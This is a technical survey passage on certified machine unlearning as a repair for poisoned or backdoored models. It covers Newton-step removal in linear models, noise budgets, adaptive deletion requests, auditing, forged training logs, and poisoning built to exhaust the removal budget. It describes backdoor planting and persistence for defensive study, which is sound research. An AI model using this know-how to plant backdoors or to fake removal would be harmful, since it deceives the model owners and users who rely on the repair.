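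By the same inequality, the repaired model's attack success rate, averaged over many runs, is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the retrained model's average rate, plus δ. The inequality also limits the chance that the repair ruins the model. If $T$ is the set of models with accuracy below 80%, the repair produces one with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times that of retraining, plus δ. However, the retrained model in this comparison includes the noise, so it may be less accurate than one trained without it.

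All this assumes that the certificate covers every poisoned sample at once, but Guo and colleagues define it for a single sample. If the owner removes samples one at a time, each with a certificate of ε, then after $k$ removals the model's distribution is within $k\varepsilon$ of that of a model retrained without those samples. For 250 samples at ε = 1, the factor in front of $p$ is $e^{250}$, which is too large to give a useful bound. The allowance δ grows too. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), two steps of (ε, δ) combine to 2ε and $(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$, so at ε = 1 the new δ is 3.7 times the original.

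Zhang and colleagues avoid this by writing the definition for a whole forget set, so that one pair of ε and δ covers all the samples. Guo and colleagues also derive a way to remove a batch in one step. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) reports evidence from membership inference attacks that dependent deletion requests may lack protection if the owner certifies each one separately. This risk may apply to poisoned samples from a single attacker, because they are likely to be related.

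A certificate also covers only the samples on the owner's list. Suppose an attacker plants 300 documents of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, and the owner finds 50. A model retrained without those 50 would still train on the other 250, which are enough to plant the backdoor, so $p$ is close to 1. The repair can fully meet the definition and still leave the backdoor in place. In general, certified removal guarantees no better behaviour than retraining would give, whether the remaining fault comes from poison the owner missed or from ordinary data.

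### When the choice of samples depends on the model

The definition holds for every sample $x$, but only when $x$ is fixed before training. In practice, people often decide what to delete after seeing the model. Gupta and colleagues call such deletion requests adaptive. In their example, security researchers publish an attack that identifies a group of people in the training data, and members of that group then ask for deletion.

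Adaptive requests can break the guarantee of even SISA, the sharded training method, which is exact for requests that don't depend on the trained models. In an example by Gupta and colleagues, the training set holds two copies of every sample, and the owner splits it at random into three shards. Each shard's model memorises its own samples and gives a dummy answer to everything else. By majority vote, the system labels a sample correctly only if its two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. Someone then requests the deletion of every sample the system labels correctly. Both copies of each remaining sample are in the same shard, so the other two models outvote the one that memorised it, and accuracy on the remaining samples is zero. Retraining from scratch would split these samples at random again, which would bring accuracy back to about two-thirds. Gupta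 and colleagues also detected a difference between SISA and retraining in experiments with neural networks on three image datasets.

The proof of certified removal assumes that the forget set does not depend on the random noise used to hide any remaining influence of the deleted data. After a poisoning attack, this assumption may fail if the noise was drawn during training. The noise then affects the model, and the forget set almost always depends on the model, because the owner finds poisoned samples by studying the model's mistakes.

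Gupta and colleagues say that a method withstands adaptive requests if it uses no randomness, or only randomness drawn after the request. They include Guo and colleagues' method, which seems to be a mistake because that method draws its noise once, at training time. An owner could make the noise independent of the removal list by adding fresh noise once the list is final, or by looking for the poison in a second model trained on the same data with different random numbers.

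For methods that can't do this, such as SISA, Gupta and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the owner's published outputs reveal the random choices only in a differentially private way. They acknowledge that the theorem is too weak to give useful parameters in most realistic settings, although modest noise was enough to defeat their attacks. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) report in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that definitions that ignore adaptive requests remain popular.

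Chourasia and Shah (2022) argue in *Forget Unlearning* that adaptive requests undermine any definition based on retraining, including that of Guo and colleagues. In their example, the model is the sum of a set of numbers, either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the sum is negative, the deletion requests cover all the negative numbers; otherwise they cover all the positive ones. The first set sums to −1, loses −2 and −1, and leaves a new model of 2. The second sums to 1, loses 1 and 2, and leaves −2. Anyone who knows the rule can tell from the new model whether the deleted data included −1 or 1, even though the owner retrained perfectly.

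This is a serious objection for privacy. It matters less for poison, since the new model is still computed only from the numbers that remain. But the deleted data determined which numbers those were, so an attacker could do harm by tricking an owner into deleting good samples. To measure how much harm well-chosen deletions can do, Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, deleted 9,000 of them in batches and retrained exactly after each batch. Accuracy was 83.2% after random deletions. It fell to 62.7% when they instead deleted the pictures that contributed most to accuracy, recalculating those contributions after each batch. A certificate doesn't protect against this, because the damage comes from retraining itself.

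Chourasia and Shah also show that a method that keeps and reuses hidden intermediate results can leak deleted data over time, even if it satisfies its guarantee for each published model. Poisoned data could similarly keep affecting later models if the owner reuses old checkpoints or cached computations.

### Checking the procedure

The guarantee describes how often a procedure would succeed over many runs, but the owner has only one repaired model. If the failure rate is limited to 2.7%, this model could still be one of the failures, and the owner cannot tell from the certificate whether it is.

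A model's parameters can't show whether it has unlearned something either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different training data can lead to practically the same parameters. The paper considers a dishonest owner who wants to prove, without changing the model, that a sample was never used. The owner has a log of the parameters and the batch of data at each training step. For each step that used the sample, the owner draws many random batches without it, computes the update that each would cause, and replaces the logged batch with the one whose update is closest to the original.

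Thudi and colleagues forged individual training steps of a small network that reads handwritten digits. With large batches, the forged step differed from the real one by about 0.000001, which a checker might attribute to rounding. They did not forge a complete training run, and a stricter checker might catch the substitution. Still, a plausible training log is weak evidence that the owner removed any data.

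In work by Shumailov and colleagues, an attacker changes what a model learns just by choosing the order of clean training data, and can teach it behaviours that the data do not contain. Clean data could therefore, in principle, produce a model with a backdoor, so a model is not necessarily safe just because its parameters could have come from clean data.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that outsiders must be able to check which algorithm the owner ran. Their criticism applies most to methods that claim success based on the final parameters. Guo and colleagues' definition already concerns the procedure, and doing nothing would satisfy it only if training were differentially private. But a customer who receives a repaired model still can't tell from its parameters whether the owner ran the certified procedure. Thudi and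 colleagues suggest verifiable computation, a family of techniques for proving that a particular computation was run.

An honest owner can also make mistakes, such as using a method outside the conditions its proof requires. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built a test for such mistakes. The auditor sets aside a pool of candidate samples, trains a model on a random half of the pool plus the rest of the data, and then unlearns that half. The auditor then uses the unlearned model to guess which candidates it was trained on. If the unlearning worked well, the guesses are hardly better than chance. More accurate guesses over repeated runs imply a larger ε, and the test uses their accuracy to calculate a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

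On a network that sorts small images into 100 classes, two methods with valid proofs passed. One of them scored about zero even with a guarantee as weak as ε = 100,000. Further training on the retain set, which has no proof, scored 81.5. The worst score, 142.5, came from a Newton-type method whose proof covers only convex (bowl-shaped) losses. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the proof did not apply.

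The audit can refute a guarantee but can't establish one. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set and has no proof, scored 79.5 on the images but only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays. The test also assumes δ = 0, while many certified methods rely on a positive δ. For the methods without proofs, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 runs of training and unlearning to calibrate the auditor and 10 more to test it. An owner who lacks the compute to retrain a model once can't audit the repair at full size, and would have to test the method on a much smaller model.

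## How certified removal works in linear models

Guo and colleagues also built a removal mechanism for linear models that meets their definition. A linear model scores an input by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. In a spam filter, each word might be a feature. The mechanism corrects all the weights in one step, calculates a limit on the remaining error, and uses random noise added during the original training to hide that error. The model's owner must therefore choose how much noise to add before knowing whether anyone will attack.

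### A loss with one lowest point

Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\,\|w\|_2^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of sample $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The last term is a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that pulls the weights towards zero. The loss $\ell$ on each sample is convex, and with the penalty it makes the total loss a bowl with a single lowest point, $w^*$. Training reaches $w^*$ from any starting position, so a repair has only one target: the lowest point of the loss on the retain set.

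Most of the experiments use logistic regression, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the loss on a sample is $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x})$. The loss is close to zero when the score $w^\top x$ has the same sign as $y$ and a large magnitude.

### The Newton update

At $w^*$ the gradient of the full loss is zero. Removing sample $x_n$ takes away its loss and its share of the penalty, which together contributed

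$$\Delta = \lambda w^* + \nabla \ell\big((w^*)^\top x_n,\, y_n\big)$$

to that gradient. The gradient on the retain set is therefore $-\Delta$, and $w^*$ is no longer the lowest point. The distance to the new lowest point depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature for the retain set at $w^*$. The repaired weights are

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

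This is one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current parameters, then moves to the quadratic's minimum.

A simple example is a spam filter with a single weight that applies equally to every email, trained without the penalty or the noise. It trains on 12 emails, nine of them labelled spam, and one of those nine is a legitimate email that an attacker mislabelled. The best weight is $\ln(9/3) \approx 1.099$, which gives every email a 75% probability of being spam. Retraining without the mislabelled email would give $\ln(8/3) \approx 0.981$. The Newton update approximates this using the mislabelled email's gradient, −0.25, and the curvature from the other 11 emails, $11 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 2.06$. The new weight is $1.099 - 0.25/2.06 \approx 0.977$. The update overshoots by about 0.003 because it uses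 the curvature at the original weight, and the curvature increases as the weight falls.

The update is exact in least-squares regression because the curvature of the squared-error loss is the same everywhere. Suppose a model with one weight is fitted to the values 1, 2 and 9 with loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$. Its best weight is their average, 4. To remove the 9, the update takes the gradient of that sample's loss, $4-9=-5$, divides it by the remaining curvature, 2, and adds the result to the weight. The new weight is $4-2.5=1.5$, the average of 1 and 2. Guo and colleagues note that ε is 0 here and no noise is needed. The owner of a least-squares model can therefore remove known poisoned samples exactly, as the owner of a naive Bayes filter can by subtracting them from its counts.

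With $d$ features and $n$ training examples, computing the Hessian takes on the order of $d^2n$ operations and inverting it about $d^3$. The owner can compute the Hessian before anyone asks for a removal. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) avoid the inversion by solving for the update iteratively. On simulated data with 1,200 samples and 300 weights, gradient descent needed more than 100 times as much arithmetic as their method to reach the same precision.

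### How noise hides the leftover

The gradient residual is the gradient of the retain-set loss at the repaired weights. In the spam example it is about −0.0075, and exact retraining would make it zero. With many weights, the residual is a vector, and its direction can reveal the deleted sample even when its length is very small.

To hide it, Guo and colleagues add a random linear term to the loss before training:

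$$L_b(w; D) = L(w; D) + b^\top w$$

The vector $b$ has one component per weight, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A model retrained on the retain set $R$ sits where $\nabla L(w;R) + b = 0$. A repaired model $\tilde w$ misses this point slightly and leaves a residual $u$:

$$\nabla L(\tilde w; R) + b = u \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \nabla L(\tilde w; R) + (b-u) = 0$$

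The right-hand equation is the condition for an exactly retrained model whose noise was $b-u$. Someone who holds the retain set and the repaired weights can calculate $b-u$, but can't separate it into $b$ and $u$. They can only check whether it looks like a typical draw of the noise. If $u$ is short compared with $\sigma$, then $b-u$ is almost as likely a draw as $b$. The noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the length of $u$ matters.

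Guo and colleagues prove that the repair is (ε, δ)-certified as long as the length of the residual stays within

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$$

This is the removal budget. For δ = 0.0001, $c$ is about 4.39, so $\sigma$ = 10 and ε = 1 give a budget of about 2.28. Adding more noise increases the budget but reduces accuracy.

An owner who trained without noise can't use this proof, but can still certify removal by adding noise to the finished weights each time they release a repaired model. Shang and colleagues and Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, take this approach and compare the result with a retrained model that has received the same kind of noise.

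### The worst case for logistic regression

The owner needs a limit on the length of the residual that holds for any sample. Guo and colleagues scale the features so that each $x_i$ has length at most 1, and then argue as follows for logistic regression without the noise term:

1. No sample's gradient is longer than 1, and the penalty keeps the length of $w^*$ below $1/\lambda$. The vector $\Delta$ is therefore no longer than 2.
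2. The penalty guarantees a curvature of at least $\lambda(n-1)$ in every direction, so the update is no longer than $2/(\lambda(n-1))$.
3. The curvature changes by at most $(n-1)/4$ per unit of distance. Over the whole update, it changes by at most $1/(2\lambda)$.
4. The residual is at most this change multiplied by the length of the update.

The result is

$$\|u\| \le \frac{1}{\lambda^2(n-1)}$$

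With $\lambda$ = 0.01 and $n$ = 10,001, each removal can use up to 1 of the budget of 2.28. Two removals fit, and a third would exceed it.

Doubling the amount of data halves the amount of the budget each removal uses, and making the penalty ten times as strong cuts it by a factor of 100. At $\lambda$ = 0.1, the same budget would cover more than 200 removals. But a strong penalty holds the weights close to zero regardless of the data, which makes the model less accurate.

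### Keeping a running total

After the first removal, the model is the exact solution for noise $b-u_1$. The second update starts from there and leaves a residual of its own, so the model becomes the exact solution for $b-u_1-u_2$. The combined residual can't be longer than the two lengths added together. The owner therefore only has to keep a running total, $\beta$:

- At training, draw the noise, minimise the loss and set $\beta$ to 0.
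- For each removal, compute the Newton update and the limit on its residual, and add that limit to $\beta$.
- If $\beta$ is still within $\sigma\varepsilon/c$, apply the update. Otherwise, retrain from scratch on the retain set with new noise and set $\beta$ back to 0.

The budget limits the combined residual, so a single ε and δ cover everything removed since the last training run. The ε values of separate certificates would add up.

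### A bound computed from the data

The worst case combines the longest possible gradient with the weakest possible curvature, and real samples rarely come close to either. Guo and colleagues therefore derive a second limit, which the owner computes for the actual samples:

$$\|u\| \le \gamma\,\|X\|_2\;\|H^{-1}\Delta\|_2\;\|XH^{-1}\Delta\|_2$$

$X$ is the matrix of features in the retain set, and $\|X\|_2$ is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. The next factor is the length of the update, and the last is the size of the resulting change in the model's scores on the retained samples. The constant $\gamma$, which is 1/4 for logistic regression, limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. On images of handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case bound.

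In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with about 12,000 training images, $\lambda$ = 0.001 and the same budget of 2.28. Under the worst-case formula, each removal would use about 83, more than the whole budget. With the data-dependent bound, each removal used about 0.017 on average, and the model handled an average of 132 removals before it had to be retrained.

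Even this bound is far larger than the true residual, as Guo and colleagues found when they computed both. An owner who adds the noise at release can avoid most of this excess. Shang and colleagues measure the actual gradient after each Newton step and take another step if the gradient is too large. They draw the noise only after these checks, so the checks can't depend on the noise.

### Removing a whole batch

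The Newton update can also remove $m$ samples at once. The owner adds up their contributions to $\Delta$, computes the curvature without any of them, and takes one step. For logistic regression the worst-case cost is

$$\frac{m^2}{\lambda^2(n-m)}$$

If all $m$ samples pull the model in the same direction, the step can be $m$ times as long and the curvature can change $m$ times as much, so removing them together can use $m^2$ times as much of the budget as removing one. Removing them one at a time uses only about $m$ times as much, because the owner measures the curvature again after each step. In the example with $\lambda$ = 0.01, removing two samples uses 2 if they are removed separately but 4 if they are removed together, which exceeds the budget.

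Under the same settings, the worst-case formula would require about 1.1 million training samples to remove 250 poisoned samples one by one, and about 270 million to remove them in a single batch.

The growth depends on which samples are in the batch. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analysed logistic regression on normally distributed features. They found that when one Newton step removes $k$ of $n$ samples from a model with $d$ features, the distance between the resulting weights and the retrained weights grows as $kd/n^2$ for a random group of samples and as $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ for the worst group, ignoring logarithmic factors. The $k^2$ term comes from unusual groups, because the samples' effects partly cancel in a random group.

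Poisoned samples come from one attacker with one aim, and some attacks, such as that of Geiping and colleagues, deliberately align the samples' gradients. The quadratic bound may therefore be tighter for them than for ordinary deletions.

### Many weights and repeated repairs

These proofs work best when a model has far more training samples than weights. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) compares one Newton step with two and concludes that one may not be enough when the numbers of samples and weights are similar. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) finds that one step can be enough if the guarantee is restated in a form suited to normally distributed noise.

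Shang and colleagues extend the analysis to long sequences of deletions. One step per deletion is enough if the owner keeps a private, noise-free copy of the weights and certifies each released model separately. The owner needs two steps to certify the whole sequence of released models, or if they can't keep a private copy, and three if both conditions apply.

Certifying the sequence is harder because someone who compares several releases learns more than from any one of them. Kuang and Xia calculate that $M$ releases, each with the same guarantee, have a joint guarantee $\sqrt{M}$ times weaker, or about 16 times weaker for 250 releases. They reduce the noise this requires by keeping the old noise at each release and adding a little more, instead of drawing new noise each time. On credit-card records, with 24,000 training samples and 16 deletions, this brought the released models closer to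 the retrained ones.

This matters mostly for privacy. An attacker can use a trigger only on the currently deployed model, so a guarantee that covers the latest release is often enough for the owner of a poisoned model.

Kuang and Xia's guarantee also covers adaptive requests, which is useful after an attack. Their general theorem assumes that all training samples are drawn independently from one population, which isn't true when some samples are planted. For logistic regression, though, they compute the necessary bounds from the observed data. Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound needs no assumption about where the samples came from.

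### The original experiments

Guo and colleagues tested the mechanism on four datasets. They removed ordinary training samples and did not simulate an attack, so the results cover speed, accuracy and the number of removals.

| Dataset | Task | Time for one removal | Time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Tell handwritten 3s from 8s | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| LSUN | Sort photographs into ten kinds of scene | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
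| SST | Tell positive film reviews from negative ones | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| SVHN | Read digits in house numbers | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

On MNIST, the model took raw pixels as input. Raising the penalty or the noise allowed more removals before retraining but lowered accuracy. The error from removal grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples removed, whether they were removed singly or in batches of ten, so the quadratic worst case did not occur at that batch size.

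For LSUN and SST, Guo and colleagues used a common design in which a large pretrained network turns each input into a list of features and a linear model classifies them. The image network had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the text network was the language model RoBERTa. The linear model for LSUN trained on a million photographs and was 88.6% accurate without support for removal. With enough noise and penalty to support more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1, its accuracy was 83.3%, and each removal was more than 250 times faster than retraining. On SST, supporting removal lowered accuracy slightly from 89.0%, and removals were about 870 times faster than retraining.

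The model loses 5.3 percentage points of accuracy on LSUN from the first day, whether or not an attack happens. The gain in speed depends on how removals arrive. Privacy requests come in one by one over months, and retraining for each would be wasteful. After an attack, the owner may have 250 samples to remove at once. Removing them one at a time takes 120 seconds, at 0.48 seconds each, and retraining the linear model takes 124. The mechanism saves much time here only if the owner removes the samples in batches.

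Like SISA with a shared pretrained network, the mechanism can't remove the influence of poison in the data that trained the large network.

The SVHN experiment addressed this by training the network under differential privacy. The ε of the whole system is the sum of the network's ε and the linear model's ε. With a total ε of about 0.1 and support for ten removals, the system reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely under differential privacy with the same guarantee. The improvement came from the linear layer, which needed much less noise and could partly compensate for the noisy features below it. However, ten removals are few for a poisoning attack, and the network's guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned samples grows.

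In *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021), Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared the Newton update with two other approximate methods on six datasets. The Newton update was the fastest overall and kept good accuracy. One of the other methods, which computes its correction from the remaining data, came closer to the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted samples. The differences were much larger when they chose deletions to do the most damage than when they deleted samples at random.

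### Why outliers cost more, and what this means for poison

Guo and colleagues sorted the MNIST digits by the length of the update needed to remove each one. The ten longest updates were for oddly shaped 3s and 8s, and the ten shortest were for typical ones. Removing a typical digit barely changes the model because the training set contains many others almost identical to it. An oddly shaped digit shifts the weights in a direction that few other samples do, so removing it takes a longer update.

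In logistic regression, a sample's gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the sample's label. A typical digit with $p$ = 0.99 has a gradient of at most 0.01. If someone flips a label and the model still gives the false label a probability of only 0.1, the gradient can be 0.9. The update appears twice in the data-dependent bound, so a gradient 90 times as long could make the removal use about 8,000 times as much of the budget, other things being equal. Mislabelled samples that the model has not learned to fit are therefore likely to use up the budget quickly.

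If the model has learned a backdoor trigger well, it predicts the attacker's label with high confidence on poisoned samples, so each one has a small gradient. The first removals may therefore use little of the error budget, and later ones may use more because fewer poisoned samples remain to support the weight the model gives the trigger.

In one simple case, the Newton update removes a backdoor completely. Suppose the trigger is a nonsense word with its own weight in a spam filter, and no sample in the retain set contains it. On the retain set, only the penalty and noise terms depend on that weight, so the loss is exactly quadratic in it. Once all the poisoned emails are removed, the update gives the weight the same value as retraining with the same noise. That value is zero plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma/(\lambda n)$, where $n$ now counts the retained samples. With $\sigma$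 = 10, $\lambda$ = 0.01 and 10,000 retained emails, this is 0.1. Small errors may remain in the weights of ordinary words that the poisoned emails also contained. A trigger made of common features, such as a yellow square on a photograph, has no weight of its own, so one step will usually leave some of its effect.

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) tests related one-step updates on poisoned data. The attack swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as "cat" and "truck", in the training set of a network with 87% accuracy on clean data. The repair corrected the labels instead of deleting the samples and recovered part of the lost performance. Memory limits made it difficult to correct all the labels in a single update. Since the model was a neural network, the proofs for linear models don't cover the result.

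### Poison that uses up the budget

An attacker can also target the removal process. Marchant and colleagues showed that slightly altered training samples can take an unusual amount of computation to remove, because requests to delete them exhaust the budget and force the owner to retrain. In their main tests, they poisoned less than 1% of the training data, which changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

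| Dataset | Removals before retraining, ordinary samples | Removals before retraining, poisoned samples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.15 | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Phone sensor data (human activity) | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% |

The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the real training set. It also kept working over a run of 500 deletion requests on the 3s and 8s, where the share that triggered retraining rose from 0.7% to 7.7%. With a weaker penalty and less noise, the first poisoned request triggered retraining.

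The certificate remains valid because the owner retrains whenever the total exceeds the budget. The attack only delays removal and adds computation. The delay is seconds or minutes for a small linear model, but it would matter more for a service that maintains many models or handles deletions every day. Marchant and colleagues tested samples designed only to slow down removal. An attacker might also try to make backdoor samples slow to remove, which would keep the backdoor in service longer.

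Several defences are possible, but all have drawbacks. The owner could screen the training data for anomalies, but small alterations are hard to detect. Rejecting every sample with a large influence would also discard unusual but genuine ones. A stronger penalty, more noise or adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs) makes the model less sensitive to single samples, but usually less accurate. On the 3s and 8s, raising the penalty strength $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the number of poisoned removals possible before retraining was needed from about 8 to 512, while accuracy on clean data fell from 95.4% to 92.6%. More training data would help, if the owner can get it.

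A removal method that never falls back on retraining would leave the attacker without a target, but Marchant and colleagues doubt it could maintain its guarantee indefinitely. Exact methods for simple models, such as naive Bayes and least-squares regression, are immune to the attack because each deletion takes the same amount of work whatever the sample contains.

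## Extending certified removal to deep networks

Guo and colleagues' proof depends on a linear model's loss being convex. A deep network's loss has many local minima, local maxima and flat regions, so several steps of the proof do not hold for it.

### Where the linear proof fails

For example, the one-weight loss $f(w) = (w^2-1)^2$ has two minima, at −1 and 1, and a local maximum between them at 0.

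Retraining can end at −1 or at 1, depending on where it starts, so a repair has no single target. Retraining real networks also gives different results from run to run. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, retrained small language models several times without a set of invented facts. In the median model family, for one in ten of these facts, the loss differed between runs by more than 0.93, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in the predicted probability.

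The Newton update can also move the weight in the wrong direction. At $w = 0.3$ the slope is about −1.09, so the loss falls as the weight increases towards 1. But the curvature there is −2.92, and dividing by a negative number reverses the step. The update moves the weight to −0.07, almost onto the hilltop. Where the curvature is zero, the update is undefined because the Hessian has no inverse.

In a bowl whose curvature is at least $\mu$ everywhere, a small gradient means that the lowest point is near, because a gradient of length $g$ puts it within $g/\mu$. In the example, however, the gradient is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so a repaired model at 1 has no gradient residual even though it is a distance of 2 from a retrained model at −1. Guo and colleagues' noise argument also fails here because it matches each draw of noise with exactly one model, and in the example several models fit the same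 draw. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that frameworks for certified removal often assume a unique solution or a unique long-run distribution of solutions, which may limit their use for complex models.

### The size of the Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. For a billion parameters that is $10^{18}$ entries, or four million terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the matrix directly takes about $p^3 = 10^{27}$ operations. Training the same model on 20 billion tokens takes

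$$6 \times 10^9 \times (2\times10^{10}) = 1.2\times10^{20}$$

operations, about eight million times fewer. A thousand processors at the speed assumed earlier would train the model in five minutes and take about 80 years to invert its Hessian. The gap widens with size, because at 20 tokens per parameter the cost of training grows with the square of $p$ and the cost of inversion with its cube.

The owner only needs the product of the inverse Hessian with one gradient, though, not the full inverse. Software for training networks can multiply a Hessian by a vector with a few times the computation needed for a gradient, without writing out the matrix. An iterative method can then compute the answer from many such products, so the size of the matrix is a smaller obstacle than the missing proof.

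### A damped Newton step

Zhang and colleagues split the task in two. They estimate the retrained parameters, prove that the estimate is off by at most $\Delta$, and hide the error with normally distributed noise of standard deviation

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

on every weight. They don't assume a convex loss, but they do assume that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $K$ and its Hessian at a rate of at most $M$. As Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, this limits the proof to networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes the popular ReLU. Training must also keep the length of the whole parameter vector below a constant $C$, which Zhang and colleagues enforce by scaling the vector back whenever it grows too long.

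To repair the Newton update, they add a damping term $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction:

$$\tilde w = w^* - (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(w^*; R)$$

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a strong enough $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible and the step stable even where the original curvature is zero or negative. In the example, $\lambda = 10$ raises the curvature from −2.92 to 7.08, and the weight moves in the right direction, from 0.3 to 0.45. But damping also shortens the step, and with a very large $\lambda$ the parameters hardly move.

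For the inverse, they use an algorithm called LiSSA, which relies on the series

$$\frac{1}{a} = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$$

For $a = 0.5$ the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. The matrix version starts with the gradient $g$ on the forget set and repeats

$$P_j = g + \left(I - \frac{H_j}{h}\right)P_{j-1}$$

where $H_j$ is the damped Hessian of one randomly chosen retained sample and $h$ is a constant at least as large as the norm of any of these Hessians. $P_j/h$ approaches the damped inverse times $g$. The experiments used 1,000 rounds. On the smallest network, the only one whose full Hessian fitted in memory, this was 470 times faster than exact inversion.

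Zhang and colleagues deleted 1,000 random training images from each of three classifiers. The largest, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and data | Test images: original / retrained / repaired | Deleted images: original / retrained / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 97.5 / 97.2 / 97.4 | 98.3 / 97.2 / 97.6 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 83.0 / 82.4 / 83.0 | 88.0 / 82.7 / 87.8 |
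| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.3 / 93.3 / 92.9 | 94.5 / 93.1 / 93.7 |

The repair was more than ten times faster than retraining and lowered test accuracy by at most 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, however, the repaired model still classified the deleted images almost exactly as well as the original did, while retraining lowered accuracy on those images by five points.

The certificates are also too weak to be useful. They chose the noise to preserve accuracy and then calculated the guarantee, getting an ε between 100 and 5,000 and a δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about $10^{43}$, which sets no practical limit on the chance that a backdoor survives. Even these figures depend on constants set by hand, including $K = 1$, which assumes that the Hessian's norm can't exceed 1. On the MNIST network, they measured a norm of about 12. They acknowledge that the calculated guarantee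 can be imprecise.

The underlying difficulty is the error bound. Before the error from the approximate inverse, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{2C(MC+\lambda)}{\lambda+\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The original and retrained parameter vectors both have length at most $C$, so they are at most $2C$ apart even if the owner does nothing. The formula gives a smaller number than $2C$ only if $\lambda_{\min}$ exceeds $MC$, and a non-convex loss rarely curves upwards that strongly in every direction. For All-CNN, $2C$ was 40, the best bound in the experiments was 43.8, and the true distance was about 26 whatever the damping. A later correction to the paper enlarges the term for the approximate inverse. With the same constants, the corrected bound would exceed 600.

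The experiment added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each weight. Even with the bound of 43.8, reaching ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 would take a standard deviation of about 190, though the norm of the network's entire weight vector is at most 20.

The worst-case bound doesn't grow with the forget set, which helps after an attack because removing 250 poisoned samples needs no more noise than removing one. Zhang and colleagues unlearned 10,000 images from a ResNet-18 in ten rounds, and the model remained usable. *SoK* surveys later methods, which restrict the update to the most important parameters, approximate the network with partly linear models, or replace the Newton step with noisy training.

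### As many weights as samples

Having many weights makes certified removal difficult even when the loss is convex. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* studies linear models in which the number of features $p$ grows in proportion to the number of samples $n$. The worst-case error can be infinite in that setting, so the paper relaxes the definition of certified removal. With probability at least $1-\varphi$ over the random draw of the dataset, the usual ratio must stay between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every forget set of up to $m$ samples. The definition gives no guarantee for the remaining datasets, which have total probability at most $\varphi$.

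Ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance to the retrained weights after removing one sample is about $1/\sqrt n$ after one Newton step and $1/n$ after two. The noise that hides a distance $r$ under this definition has a length of about $pr/\varepsilon$, and it shifts a typical prediction by its length divided by $\sqrt n$. Take $n = p = 10{,}000$ and ε = 1:

| Newton steps | Distance to hide | Length of the noise | Shift in a prediction |
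|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |

Typical scores in these models are around 1, so the noise after one step overwhelms them. More data doesn't help, because the shift stays the same as $n$ and $p$ grow together. Two steps are enough for any fixed number of deletions.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* attributes the need for the second step to the definition. The paper instead requires that telling a repaired model from a retrained one be at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions whose means differ by ε standard deviations. Normal noise then suffices, and its length grows with $\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. In the example, the noise has a length of about 1 after a single step and shifts a prediction by about 0.01.

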